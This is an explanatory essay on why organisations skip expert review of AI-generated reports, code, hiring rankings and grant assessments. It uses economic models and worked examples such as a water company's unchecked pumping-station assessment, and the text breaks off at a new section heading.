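# Why organisations replace expert checking with trust in AI output: management, hiring and grant decisions

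## What expert checking does and why organisations economise on it

Expert checking means having work reviewed by someone who knows the field well enough to tell correct work from work that only looks correct. A structural engineer does this when going over a colleague's load calculations, and so does a scientist refereeing a grant proposal. Organisations have always rationed expert checking because few people can do it and those people have other work. They now ration it much more tightly because AI systems write reports, code, candidate rankings and grant assessments in minutes, and the amount of work that should be checked has grown far faster than the number of people able to check it.

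Suppose a manager at a water company, who has no engineering training, must decide whether an old pumping station can take a larger pump. A colleague sends her a polished 30-page technical assessment written by an AI system, with calculations, a table of risks and a list of references. It concludes that the building needs no reinforcement. She can approve the assessment, pay an engineer to spend two or three days checking it, or reject it and do without it.

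Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, estimate that generating a plausible 50-page report with AI takes 15 to 30 minutes, after which a reviewer spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting it. They describe a new division of labour inside organisations, in which people who are good at prompting produce proposals and reports on subjects they do not know, then send them to the experts for a "sanity check" and a final endorsement.

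The time, money and skill needed to find out whether a piece of work is correct need not rise or fall with what it took to produce. In the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei describes how the balance varies between tasks. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Checking the pumping-station assessment is similar to fact-checking an essay, because any figure in it may rest on a drawing or a soil record that the engineer has to find.

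### What the manager can and cannot see

Economists would call the manager's situation a principal-agent problem, in which one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows or does things the principal cannot observe. In the textbook case, the agent has his own interests and may shirk or mislead. The manager's problem can arise without any bad motive, because the assessment may contain errors she cannot see. She is also an agent, since the company's owners and customers cannot easily see whether she had the work checked or just signed it.

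The manager is buying something that resembles a credence good, a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. The idea goes back to *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973), and the usual illustration is car repair. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains that the owner can tell whether the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment. The mechanic can therefore do unnecessary work or charge for more work than he did. He can also do too little, but the owner will notice if the car still does not start. The manager has less evidence than the car owner, because an overloaded floor may stand for years before it cracks.

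According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer, such buyers are protected, under some further market conditions, if they can verify what the expert did (for example, by asking a mechanic for the replaced part) or if the expert is liable when the treatment proves inadequate. An engineering firm that signs an assessment takes on some liability to the manager, but an AI system takes on none. Tate and Yang note that the law treats these tools as property, which cannot bear duties, so responsibility falls on people, most often on the organisation using the tool. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) treats generative AI as a supplier in credence goods markets, since people now turn to it for medical, legal and financial advice.

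A manager who cannot judge the substance of an assessment looks for a signal, which is something observable that reveals hidden ability because able people can produce it more easily. A coherent 30-page assessment used to be a fair signal, because someone who understood pumping stations could write one in a week and someone who did not would struggle to write one at all. The economists Fahn and Li argue that length, polish and coherence were always imperfect signs of effort, and that with AI they no longer indicate effort. When everyone can produce a polished assessment for the same few cents, the manager can no longer use polish to tell who understands the subject.

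The manager still holds the right to say no, which raises the question of what that right is worth. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, which comes from knowing more. In their model a principal and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. The principal succeeds with probability *E*, and then picks her favourite project, worth *B* to her. If she fails, and the subordinate succeeds (probability *e*), he proposes his own favourite, which is worth on average a fraction *α* of *B* to her. Her expected payoff is

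*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − the cost of her own effort to learn.

A principal who has learned nothing does best to rubber-stamp the proposal, because *α*, the chance that the agent's preferred project is also hers, is above zero, and a project she picked blindly might be much worse. Overload and urgency lower *E*, her chance of becoming informed, and so shift real authority to subordinates. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the finished document usually have to accept it.

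Rubber-stamping can therefore be rational, and it was common long before AI. But the argument assumes that a subordinate who has learned nothing would rather admit it and recommend doing nothing, since a bad project would hurt him too, so any proposal he makes is evidence that he has learned something. That fits the pumping station badly, because an AI can produce a complete assessment whether or not its analysis is sound, and the colleague who prompted it may know no more about pumps than the manager does. The manager then has formal authority over the decision, but quite possibly nobody in the company has real authority over it.

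### Why the check goes first

The engineer's fee would appear in this month's accounts and the delay in this week's schedule. If the engineer finds a mistake, the check may prevent a cracked floor, but neither record would show that benefit. If the engineer finds nothing, the money looks wasted, although the manager has learned something from the check.

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes how cutting corners becomes routine in factories and engineering departments. When a team falls behind its target, people first work longer hours. Once they can't add more hours, they take time from maintenance, documentation and improvement. Output rises at once, and because machines and procedures decay slowly, the shortcut seems harmless to the supervisor during what Repenning and Sterman call a "grace period". Later, breakdowns put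 the team further behind and increase the pressure to cut corners, so the emergency measure becomes the normal way of working.

As with skipped maintenance, the harm from skipping expert checking comes later, but it is harder to trace. A neglected machine usually breaks down in the same factory where the maintenance was skipped, and someone there can connect the two. An unchecked assessment may cause harm in another department, or after the manager has moved on, and then nobody learns from the mistake.

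Organisations also tend to reward what they can count. They reward a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what they want, such as reports delivered for problems solved. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. A worker paid by the piece may turn out more pieces of lower quality if quality is hard to measure. Critics of paying teachers by test scores object that teachers will drop whatever the test leaves out. Stronger rewards for the measurable part draw attention away from the rest, so an employer may do better with a flat wage. Fahn and Li apply the same reasoning to AI. Documents and slides are visible, but the work of checking them mostly isn't, so staff evaluated on deliverables have a strong incentive to produce more and check less.

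Even so, hiring the engineer is not always the best choice. A day the engineer spends checking a sound assessment is a day not spent checking an unsound one elsewhere, and some errors cost less to repair than to prevent. Economists have built formal models of when skipping the check is worthwhile, and researchers have run experiments on how managers handle work they cannot judge. The decision depends largely on what grounds the manager has for trusting the assessment.

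### Three grounds for trusting a machine

One ground for trust is validation, which means testing a tool on a sample of cases, against later results or independent expert judgement, before relying on it. The water company could give the AI system the files of a few hundred stations that engineers have already assessed, and count how often it misses a weakness that they found. If it does well, the manager can reasonably approve its next assessment without following the calculations. If the same test shows that engineers miss more, she may do better with the tool than with an engineer. But the evidence covers only the tested version of the tool and stations like those in the sample. A small sample can also miss rare failures. A tool that makes a dangerous error in one case out of a hundred has about a 60 per cent chance of getting through a sample of fifty without making one.

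People can also trust output because it is easy to check, and then its source hardly matters. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample, found with the AI model Claude Fable, to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about maps built from polynomials. According to the conjecture, if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. The counterexample is a formula in three variables. As Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* explains, it has a constant determinant but sends several input points to the same output, so nothing can reverse it. The formula was very hard to find, but some work with fractions is enough to check that the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both go to (−1/4, 0, 0). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit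 Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the result in Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only when every step follows. Their entry is dated the day of the announcement.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call this "easy verification", and point out that people can use such results safely without understanding how the AI system works. Software can come close to this when good tests exist. Wei observes that people can often make checking easy by doing work beforehand, as when programmers write thorough tests that any later solution must pass. But code can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody thought to include.

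The remaining category is output that merely looks good. The manager's assessment belongs here unless someone has validated the tool or found an easy way to check its conclusion. The assessment may well be correct, since strong AI systems are often right, and a manager who approves everything on sight could go a long time without an accident. But she doesn't know how often the system is wrong about pumping stations, and she can't tell from how fluently it writes. Asking a second AI system to review the first helps only if there are grounds for trusting the second, and Catalini and colleagues warn that two systems may share the same blind spots.

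A single document can need both simple checks and expert judgement. In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee to the Australian government over a 237-page report with apparent AI-generated errors, including citations of nonexistent papers and a misattributed legal quotation. Fahn and Li, who describe the case, allow that the broad conclusions may have been defensible. Anyone with a library catalogue could have caught the invented papers. Only a specialist could judge whether the conclusions were right, and that would have been true even if every reference had been correct.

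Organisations can be justified in relying on a machine, sometimes in preference to a person, if it has been validated or its output is cheap to check. The problems in management, hiring and research funding come mostly from output that only looks good and would be expensive to check properly.

### Management, hiring and grants

Management, hiring and grant decisions differ in who decides, who bears the consequences of a mistake, and how long the mistake takes to show. Catalini and colleagues illustrate the extremes of this delay with a compiler, which reports a programming error within milliseconds, and a venture investment, which may take years to prove good or bad. They count the delay as part of the cost of verification because someone remains responsible for any error not yet found.

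Errors in the reports and code that managers approve can surface almost immediately or years later. A program that crashes on its first run embarrasses its author that day. A wrong assumption about a station's floor may not come to light for a decade, and then customers or whoever runs the station must pay for it. The decision to approve the work usually belongs to one person with a budget and a deadline, who may know little about the field.

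In hiring, a recruiter or department head decides, often after software has ranked the applicants. A poor appointment harms the employer and the new colleagues, who tend to notice within months. When the software ranks a good applicant too low, most of the harm falls on the applicant. The employer never sees that person at work, so its records include the bad appointments but not the good applicants it missed. A ranking tool can therefore look excellent on those records even if it turns away many of the best candidates.

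Research funders start from a different position because many already pay for expert checking through peer review. They have to choose how much of it to replace, and for which proposals. Officials and panels decide how to spend money that is usually public or charitable, and a funded project may take five or ten years to show whether it was worth funding. If a proposal is rejected, nobody finds out whether it was worth funding unless someone else pays for the work. When a worthwhile proposal is rejected, the applicant and the people who would have used the result lose out, but they cannot know it.

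## When skipping the check pays

People sometimes pass on AI output unchecked because they are careless or too trusting. A careful person who knows exactly how often the AI is wrong may do the same, because he has to do the checking while others bear much of the loss from an error. Economists and computer scientists have modelled this choice for an employee doing a task, an employer deciding what to reward, and a company whose mistakes harm outsiders.

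### An employee who can do the work or hand it over

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who can do a task himself or give it to an AI system. For example, a staff engineer who assesses pumping stations for the water company could do the calculations himself, or he could have an AI write the assessment and then decide how closely to check it.

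He chooses two quantities. Delegation, *d*, is the probability that he gives the job to the AI. Checking effort, *s*, runs from 0, when he passes the assessment on unread, to 1, when he checks it as thoroughly as he can. A detection function, *φ*(*s*), gives the chance that this much effort reveals an error if there is one. With no effort he finds nothing, so *φ*(0) = 0. Each extra bit of effort reveals less than the one before, since he finds the obvious errors first. When he finds an error, he redoes the job himself.

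If the engineer working alone succeeds with probability *w*, and the AI with probability *a*, a delegated job succeeds with probability

*a* + (1 − *a*) *φ*(*s*) *w*.

The second term covers the cases in which the AI is wrong, the engineer notices, and his own attempt is right. If doing the job himself takes effort *c*, a delegated job costs him on average

*s* + (1 − *a*) *φ*(*s*) *c*,

which is the effort of checking plus the effort of redoing the work whenever he finds an error.

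The engineer and the company gain different amounts from success and lose different amounts from failure, and the company usually has more at stake. The engineer takes all of his effort into account, while the company considers only a fraction of it, for example through the higher pay it must offer for a heavier workload. The company judges him by whether the job succeeded and does not see how he did it. This assumption is realistic, since staff often use AI without telling their managers. Catalini and colleagues note that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, calls such people "secret cyborgs".

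In the default example of Huang and colleagues, the employee succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. Success is worth 8 to the employee and failure costs him 6, in arbitrary units. For the employer the figures are 14 and 12, and it bears 30 per cent of his effort. Using the AI is free. Take an engineer of middling speed, for whom doing the job himself costs 2.5. If he works manually, his payoff is

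0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0,

and the company's is

0.75 × 14 − 0.25 × 12 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75.

Under pure delegation, the engineer hands the job to the AI and passes on the result unchecked. He gets 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1, and the company gets 0.65 × 14 − 0.35 × 12 = 4.9. He knows that the AI is less accurate than he is. The ten-point drop in the success rate lowers his payoff by 1.4, but he saves 2.5 in effort. The same drop lowers the company's payoff by 2.6, and it saves only 0.75. He gains 1.1 overall, while the company loses 1.85, more than a quarter of what it used to get from him. The company's payoff is also now below the 6.4 that the example sets as the standard for an acceptable employee, which he met before he had the AI.

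Whether he checks depends on how good he is at it. Huang and colleagues describe this skill with a number *α*, and in the example

*φ*(*s*) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2*αs*).

Finding an error gives the engineer a 75 per cent chance of turning a failure into a success, which is a swing of 14 for him, at the price of doing the job after all. Since the AI is wrong 35 per cent of the time, the prospect is worth 0.35 × (0.75 × 14 − 2.5) = 2.8 to him. His payoff from delegating is therefore 3.1 + 2.8*φ*(*s*) − *s*. The first moments of checking raise *φ* at a rate of 2*α*, so they bring him 5.6*α* per unit of effort and cost him 1. If *α* is below about 0.18, even the first glance is not worth his while, and he checks nothing. Above that level he checks until the next bit of effort costs as much as it brings in, which happens at

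*s* = (√(5.6*α*) − 1) / 2*α*.

| How the engineer works | Success rate | Engineer's payoff | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Pure delegation | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Verified delegation, weak checker (*α* = 0.3) | 71% | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Verified delegation, skilled checker (*α* = 1) | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

The skilled checker puts in about two-thirds of the possible effort (*s* ≈ 0.68) and catches 58 per cent of the AI's errors. Both he and the company do much better than they did without AI. The weak checker puts in about half the possible effort, yet the company would be better off if he had never had the AI. The company gains from his using it only when *α* exceeds about 0.37. A manager who hears that her staff "always look over" what the AI writes therefore learns little about whether the company benefits, because that depends on how many errors they catch.

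Even the skilled checker stops checking sooner than the company would like. If he checked as thoroughly as possible, the company's payoff would rise from 8.5 to 9.0, but his own would fall from 4.03 to 3.97, because he makes all the extra effort and gets only part of the benefit.

### Sudden changes in behaviour

In this model, people switch to delegating all at once as AI improves, rather than handing over a little more work each time. For any given amount of checking, the engineer's payoff changes in a straight line as *d* goes from 0 to 1, so he delegates everything if delegating is even slightly better for him, and nothing if it is slightly worse.

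Suppose an engineer is such a poor checker that he would never check the AI's work. He either does the job himself or passes on whatever the AI writes, and he is indifferent between the two when doing it himself takes exactly 1.4 units of effort. At 1.39 he does all the work himself and the company gets about 7.1, but at 1.41 he passes on the AI's output and the company gets 4.9. Two engineers who looked almost identical before AI can therefore produce very different results for the company afterwards.

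Better checking skills can also prompt an engineer to start delegating. One who works fast, with a manual cost of 1.0, prefers to do the job himself as long as his checking skill is below about 0.35. Just above that level, he delegates and puts in three-quarters of the possible checking effort. The success rate falls from 75 to 74 per cent, and the company's payoff falls from 7.2 to 7.0. The payoff recovers only once his skill reaches about 0.39, so some training in checking can leave an employer slightly worse off if the training stops too soon.

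In the default example, checking increases gradually. The weakest checkers do none, those just above the threshold do a little, and the amount grows from there. Huang and colleagues show that this changes when the first bit of effort reveals almost nothing, as with a report whose errors become visible only after one has read it all. People then check either properly or not at all. If delegating becomes more awkward as one hands over more work, the switch from manual work to delegation becomes gradual instead of sudden. A large company would probably see a gradual change in any case, because its employees differ in speed and skill and would not all switch on the same day. The model's sudden jumps are better read as a warning about individuals, whose past care is a poor guide to what they will do once the tools change.

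A better AI tool can leave an organisation worse off. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65 to 70 per cent. The fast engineer's payoff from pure delegation rises from 3.1 to 3.8, which is more than the 3.5 he gets from doing the job himself. If he is a poor checker, he switches to pure delegation, and the company's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2. In a related result cited by Catalini and colleagues, Susan Athey and co-authors show that when an AI often makes the decision, staff have less reason to find things out for themselves. An organisation may then do better to leave the decision to people, even if the AI predicts more accurately.

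The harmful range ends when the AI succeeds about 74 per cent of the time for the fast engineer, and 72 per cent for the slower one. Above these thresholds, the company gets more from the engineer's unchecked delegation than from his manual work. Both are slightly below the engineers' own success rate of 75 per cent because delegation also saves the company a little on their effort. With an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, pure delegation gives the company 8.8, more than it got from the skilled checker working with the weaker AI. Checking could add to that, but insisting on manual work would leave the company worse off. The conflict between employee and employer arises when the AI is somewhat worse than the person it replaces, as it is in the default example.

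Huang and colleagues say they chose the numbers to make the effects visible. They also fitted the model to data from one clinician reading chest X-rays, counting a case as a success only if the clinician agreed with expert radiologists on all fourteen possible findings. Over 38 cases, the success rate was 45 per cent for the clinician alone, 40 per cent for the clinician with the AI's predictions on screen, and 37 per cent for the AI alone. The fitted model implies that this clinician should work without AI, which agrees with the success rates but is weak support for the model. Sessions with AI took longer than those without, and the AI appears to save time only after Huang and colleagues subtract an allowance for handling the software. They also drop the few cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI prediction, because the model does not allow for them. In the model, checking can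 only catch errors, but real checkers also introduce some, so checking is worth less than the formulas suggest. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to estimate the model's quantities from real records and do not claim that it tests the theory.

The engineer in the model skips the check on the basis of accurate beliefs about the AI's error rate, his own skill and his own interests. A mistaken belief makes matters worse. If the fast engineer is a poor checker and thinks the AI succeeds 70 per cent of the time when the true figure is 65, he delegates and leaves the company with 4.9 instead of 7.2. But correcting such a belief would not help with the slower engineer, who delegates even when he knows the true rate.

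### What a count of reports rewards

The examples so far treat the engineer's stakes as fixed, but an employer partly sets them through pay, bonuses and promotion. Huang and colleagues also study employers who give the employee a larger share of the gain from success, or who reward checking when they can observe it. Such rewards depend on what the employer can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom studied jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the tasks. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016) lists this case among Holmstrom's contributions.

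In their model an employee divides his attention among several tasks. The employer sees a noisy measure of some of them and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit measured. The employee values this arrangement at

expected pay − cost of effort − ½*r* × variance of pay,

where *r* stands for his dislike of risk. The last term matters because measures are noisy, and a person whose pay depends on them may lose money through bad luck. The employer looks for the rates that make the total gain to both sides as large as possible, knowing that the employee will respond by doing whatever suits him best. The fixed sum only settles how they divide that gain.

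Suppose an analyst writes reports and checks them, and finds an hour of each equally tiring. The employer can count reports but can't see checking, so it can only base a bonus on the reports. Even a small bonus then leads the analyst to spend all their time writing. In general, the harder a task is to measure, the less an employer should reward other tasks that compete with it for time.

In a made-up example, an analyst works 40 hours a week and writes reports with AI. An unchecked report takes her two hours and a checked one takes five, so each week she can deliver 20 unchecked reports or 8 checked ones. Each report is worth $2,000 to the company. Fifteen per cent of unchecked reports contain an error that costs $12,000, and checking catches every error.

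| | 20 unchecked reports | 8 checked reports |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the reports | $40,000 | $16,000 |
| Expected cost of errors | $36,000 | $0 |
| Net value to the company | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| Pay at a bonus of $100 per report | $2,000 | $800 |

The analyst's bonus is two and a half times as large if she skips the checks, even though the company gains four times as much from the checked reports. Her manager's figures would also look better, because she would send out twenty reports instead of eight.

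AI greatly increases this temptation. Suppose that before AI a report took 20 hours to write and the same three hours to check. The analyst could finish two unchecked reports a week or about 1.7 checked ones, so skipping the checks raised her bonus by only 15 per cent. Many people would have given that up to do the job properly. Once writing takes two hours, skipping the checks raises the bonus by 150 per cent. A pay scheme that did little harm for years can become harmful simply because one part of the job has become much faster.

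In the same example, the company should want her to skip the check if errors are rare enough. At an error rate of 15 per cent, checking a report takes three hours and prevents an average loss of $1,800, or $600 an hour. An unchecked report brings in $200 net for two hours' work, or $100 an hour, so her time is better spent checking. If only 10 per cent of unchecked reports contained an error, both uses of her time would be worth $400 an hour. At 5 per cent, twenty unchecked reports would be worth $28,000 to the company and eight checked ones still $16,000, so counting reports would reward the right behaviour. But the count is the same whether the error rate is 5 per cent or 15, so the company would have to check a sample of reports to find out which rate applies.

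Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for whatever competes with it. Dropping the bonus on reports therefore encourages checking, even though nobody can measure it. In their model, it also helps to put the easily measured tasks into one job and the others into another, so that a bonus for writing doesn't pull anyone away from checking. A flat salary removes a reason to neglect checking but doesn't reward it, so it works only if the analyst is willing to do the job well for other reasons, such as professional pride or the wish to keep her position.

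The theory has some support from outside AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on the electronics industry, where companies tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents when parts of a seller's performance were hard to measure. They also note that a publication may pay freelance writers by the word but give its staff reporters a salary. This fits the idea that employers use weaker incentives when they cannot measure everything they want from a worker. But these patterns do not show how strongly people respond when AI changes the speed of one task, and an analyst who cares about her reputation may respond much less than the arithmetic suggests.

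### When outsiders bear the loss

So far the employee has skipped checks that the company wanted. The company may also prefer to skip them if somebody else pays for its mistakes. In the example of the reports, suppose that half of the $12,000 cost of an error falls on customers who never trace it back to the company. The company now expects to lose only $900 on each unchecked report. Twenty unchecked reports bring it $22,000, compared with $16,000 for eight checked ones, so it makes more money by not checking. The unchecked reports are still worth only $4,000 when the customers' losses are included. With these numbers, the company gains from skipping the checks whenever it bears less than two-thirds of the damage.

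Catalini and colleagues build a theory of the whole economy around this situation. They compare two costs for every kind of task. The cost to automate is

complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × accumulated knowledge),

so it falls as computers improve and as people record more of what they know. The cost to verify is

expert's wage × delay before errors show ÷ expert's experience.

An AI takes over a task when the cost to automate falls below what a person would be paid for it. Checking happens when the cost to verify is below the verification budget, the most that an organisation is willing to spend on making sure. The two conditions divide work into four zones, for which everyday examples might look like this:

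| Zone | Is AI cheaper than a person? | Does checking fit the budget? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | Code that must pass thorough tests |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | A pumping-station assessment when nobody will pay an engineer to check it |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | Rewiring a house, which an inspector can test quickly |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Settling a long feud between two departments |

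As computing gets cheaper, tasks move into the top two rows of the table. Whether they fall in the Safe Industrial Zone or the Runaway Risk Zone depends on the cost of checking, which Catalini and colleagues expect to stay high because checking relies on experienced people. They add that hiring a better expert may not lower the cost. Someone with twice the experience might check a report in half the time, but if she charges more than twice as much per hour, the check costs more. They also expect experience to become scarcer as AI takes over the junior work that provides it.

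In this model, a company raises its verification budget until another dollar of checking would save it less than a dollar in what it expects to pay for missed errors. The budget therefore depends on how much of the damage falls on the company, through lawsuits, insurance premiums, fines or a lost reputation. A company that bears most of the damage checks a great deal, and checks more as it uses more AI, while one that bears almost none cuts its budget towards the minimum, however large the harm to others. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect companies to keep hiring expert checkers in health care, finance and defence, where failure is expensive for whoever causes it, and to do without them where the harm is spread thinly over many people.

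They give another reason why companies check too little. When one company checks its AI carefully, others benefit from the resulting tools, precedents and knowledge. Because the company pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, it checks less than would be best for everyone. The problem is worse when buyers cannot tell checked output from unchecked output, because they will not pay extra for checking, and careful suppliers lose business to cheaper ones. The same can happen in other credence-goods markets, such as car repair.

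Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Redrawing the AI Map*. They argue that when checking is costly, or when an organisation cannot pass responsibility to someone else, it will keep control of the evidence, the review and the sign-off, even if outside AI systems do the work. The same firm might outsource the extraction of data from documents, approve audits itself, and let AI draft legal text while controlling what it files. Both theories can be right, because they describe different conditions. Costly checking is a reason to skip the check unless somebody will have to defend the result, in which case it is a reason to keep control. But an organisation that keeps the sign-off may still skip the checking, as the staff engineer in the earlier example could by signing an assessment he had never read.

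The zones are useful, but they leave out how often the AI is wrong. A task in which an AI makes one harmless slip in ten thousand documents would still fall in the Runaway Risk Zone if checking each document cost more than the organisation was willing to spend. Skipping the check would be sensible there, despite the zone's name. Catalini and colleagues account for AI reliability when they add up the damage across the economy, but not when they sort individual tasks. Whether a check counts as unaffordable also depends on how much the organisation chooses to spend. Three days of an engineer's time costs little compared with a collapsed floor, and the pumping-station assessment falls in the risky zone only because the budget is too low.

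Their formula for the cost to verify has a similar problem. It multiplies the expert's wage by the whole delay before an error would show. A faulty floor may take ten years to crack, but an engineer who knows what to look for can find the fault this week. The formula divides by experience to allow for this, but still combines the work of checking and the risk of waiting into one cost. An organisation can often separate them, for instance by paying for a short review and insuring against whatever the review misses.

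The water company can also validate the tool instead of checking every document. If its engineers check 300 assessments and it then relies on the AI for 10,000 similar ones, the validation adds only 3 per cent of the price of a check to each. Catalini and colleagues accept that organisations will have to check samples, but regard this mainly as rationing forced by the shortage of experts. But when a stable tool does similar work repeatedly, a good sample may give the company all the information it needs.

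### Can AI do the checking?

The gloomier predictions of Catalini and colleagues depend on checking being limited by human time. If machines could check work as easily as they produce it, the effort needed for both would fall together and the Runaway Risk Zone need not grow. This already happens in some fields, as with formal proof. Referees did not have to confirm that each step followed in the computer-checked refutation of the Jacobian conjecture described earlier, and they would not have had to for a proof a thousand times longer.

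Catalini and colleagues' answer is partly a matter of definition. They count a check as human verification only if nobody has yet turned it into something a machine can measure. Once a programmer writes a test that code must pass, they class running the test as execution, like other automated work. On this definition, verification will always need people, because any check that stops needing them no longer counts as verification. We cannot tell from the definition how much checking will be left for people. The amount could shrink quickly in programming and mathematics if people in those fields keep turning more of their judgement into tests and formal proofs.

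Some expert checking will be hard to remove. A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true. Software could verify every calculation in the pumping-station assessment and still not detect that somebody cut a hole in the floor in 1987 without updating the drawings. Someone has to inspect the building, or at least know that it needs inspecting.

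Most reports, however, fall well short of formal proof, and the practical option is to have a second AI system read them. Catalini and colleagues expect organisations to do this on a large scale, because AI checks get cheaper as computing does, until they cost less than any human expert. They call the result a "false confidence trap". Two systems trained on similar material are likely to make similar mistakes, so the second may approve the errors it should catch. The organisation then records more and more of its work as verified while the quality goes down. In their equations, AI systems drift from what people want many times faster when AI does the checking.

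They assume that factor rather than estimate it, and its size matters a good deal. In the earlier example, 15 per cent of the analyst's reports contain an error. Suppose the company tests an AI checker on reports written by people and finds that it catches 80 per cent of the errors. The company expects the same for reports written by AI, which would leave errors in 3 per cent of them. But half of the errors in the AI's reports come from misconceptions that the checker shares. It misses all of those and catches 80 per cent of the rest, so it catches only 40 per cent overall, and 9 per cent of the reports go out with an error.

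A checker that misses many errors can still be worth using if the alternative is a slow human check or none. If each error costs $12,000 and the AI check takes none of the analyst's time, twenty AI-checked reports are worth $18,400 to the company. That is well below the $32,800 it expected, but more than the $16,000 from eight reports checked by a person and far more than the $4,000 from twenty unchecked reports.

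The outcome changes if each error costs $30,000. The company expects to make $22,000 from twenty AI-checked reports, so it again chooses them over the eight checked by a person, but it actually loses $14,000. It makes this choice because it underestimates the effect of the shared blind spots. If it had known that 9 per cent of the reports would be wrong, it would have paid for the human check.

So the risk of shared blind spots is a good reason not to assume that an AI checker's record in one setting will hold in another, but a weaker reason to avoid AI checkers altogether. A company can measure the overlap by running the checker on AI-written reports whose errors experts have already found and counting how many it catches. It can also reduce the overlap by giving the checker different information or tools, such as the original site survey or a standard engineering program that recalculates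 the loads. Human experts should be tested the same way. Two engineers who learned from the same textbook may well overlook the same error, although the examples above assumed that a person catches every one.

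## How managers approve work they cannot judge

The engineer and the analyst in the earlier examples knew how often the AI was wrong and could find its errors by checking. Many people who approve AI output know neither its error rate nor what an error would look like. They also rarely get the work straight from the AI system. Two or three colleagues may have handled a document before they sign it, and each colleague knows something different about where it came from.

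### From the first draft to the client

Suppose a planner at the water company, who is not an engineer, has an AI system write the assessment of the pumping station. He sends it to a budget officer, who builds a spending request around it. The manager signs the request and writes to a property developer to confirm that the station will be able to serve 400 new houses. The developer then buys the land.

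The planner knows most about how the assessment was produced. He knows that an AI wrote it in twenty minutes, which drawings he gave it, and whether its answer changed when he asked again. He can't judge the engineering, and a mistake will do him little harm, because his task was to deliver an assessment. The budget officer sees only the finished document. She can check that the totals add up, and if the text is muddled she loses an afternoon working out what it means. The manager sees the same document and knows that two colleagues have passed it on. She will have to answer for it if the floor cracks while she is still in the job. The developer has the most money at stake but sees only a signed letter from a water company.

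Each approval looks to the next person like evidence that somebody has checked the work. Suppose that 15 per cent of such assessments contain a serious error. If the planner, the officer and the manager each stopped half of the flawed assessments that reached them, about 2 per cent of those that got through would contain a serious error. If all three passed everything on, the figure would still be 15 per cent, but the developer would receive the same letter.

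According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write software, an approval may be meaningless because the person giving it sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check, or lacks the authority to stop the work. The manager has the authority, but she sees none of what the planner saw, and the only check that would settle the matter would take an engineer three days.

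### The evaluation tax

Fahn and Li use the term "evaluation tax" for the attention an organisation has to move from producing work to verifying it once drafts become easy to write. The checking falls mainly to its most capable people, whose job shifts from writing first drafts to judging whether the claims in other people's drafts hold up. Suppose five planners each spend half an hour on an assessment that nobody would have attempted before AI, and the engineer needs three days to check each one. The planners' two and a half hours of work then take up three working weeks of the engineer's time. Nobody's budget shows this transfer, and the engineer can avoid it only by refusing the work or reading it less carefully.

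Some of the drafts that cause this trouble have acquired a name, "workslop". Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, quotes the definition from the *Harvard Business Review* article that introduced the word: AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but doesn't do much to advance the task. The article drew on a survey of 1,150 full-time American employees by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. About 40 per cent said they had received workslop in the past month, and they reported spending nearly two hours on each instance. From their salaries the researchers put the cost at $186 a month for each person affected. For a company of 10,000 people, that comes to roughly

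10,000 × 0.41 × $186 × 12 ≈ $9 million a year.

Collins places the article among the eye-catching AI statistics that rest on shaky methods, and there are good reasons for caution. The survey recorded what recipients remembered and how they judged their colleagues' work. The $9 million figure doesn't subtract the time that senders saved or allow for the bad memos that people wrote and read before AI. But the survey probably also understates the problem in one way, because people can report only the workslop they recognised. The budget officer would not report a wrong assessment that she had taken for a sound one.

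*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) helps explain the supply of such work. Its model of pay and job design assumes that AI makes every level of performance easier to achieve, but satisfactory performance most of all. Work that is just good enough to pass therefore becomes much easier to produce relative to excellent work. When the person approving work cannot judge its substance, the work may need to be little more than tidy to pass.

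### When the AI has a job title

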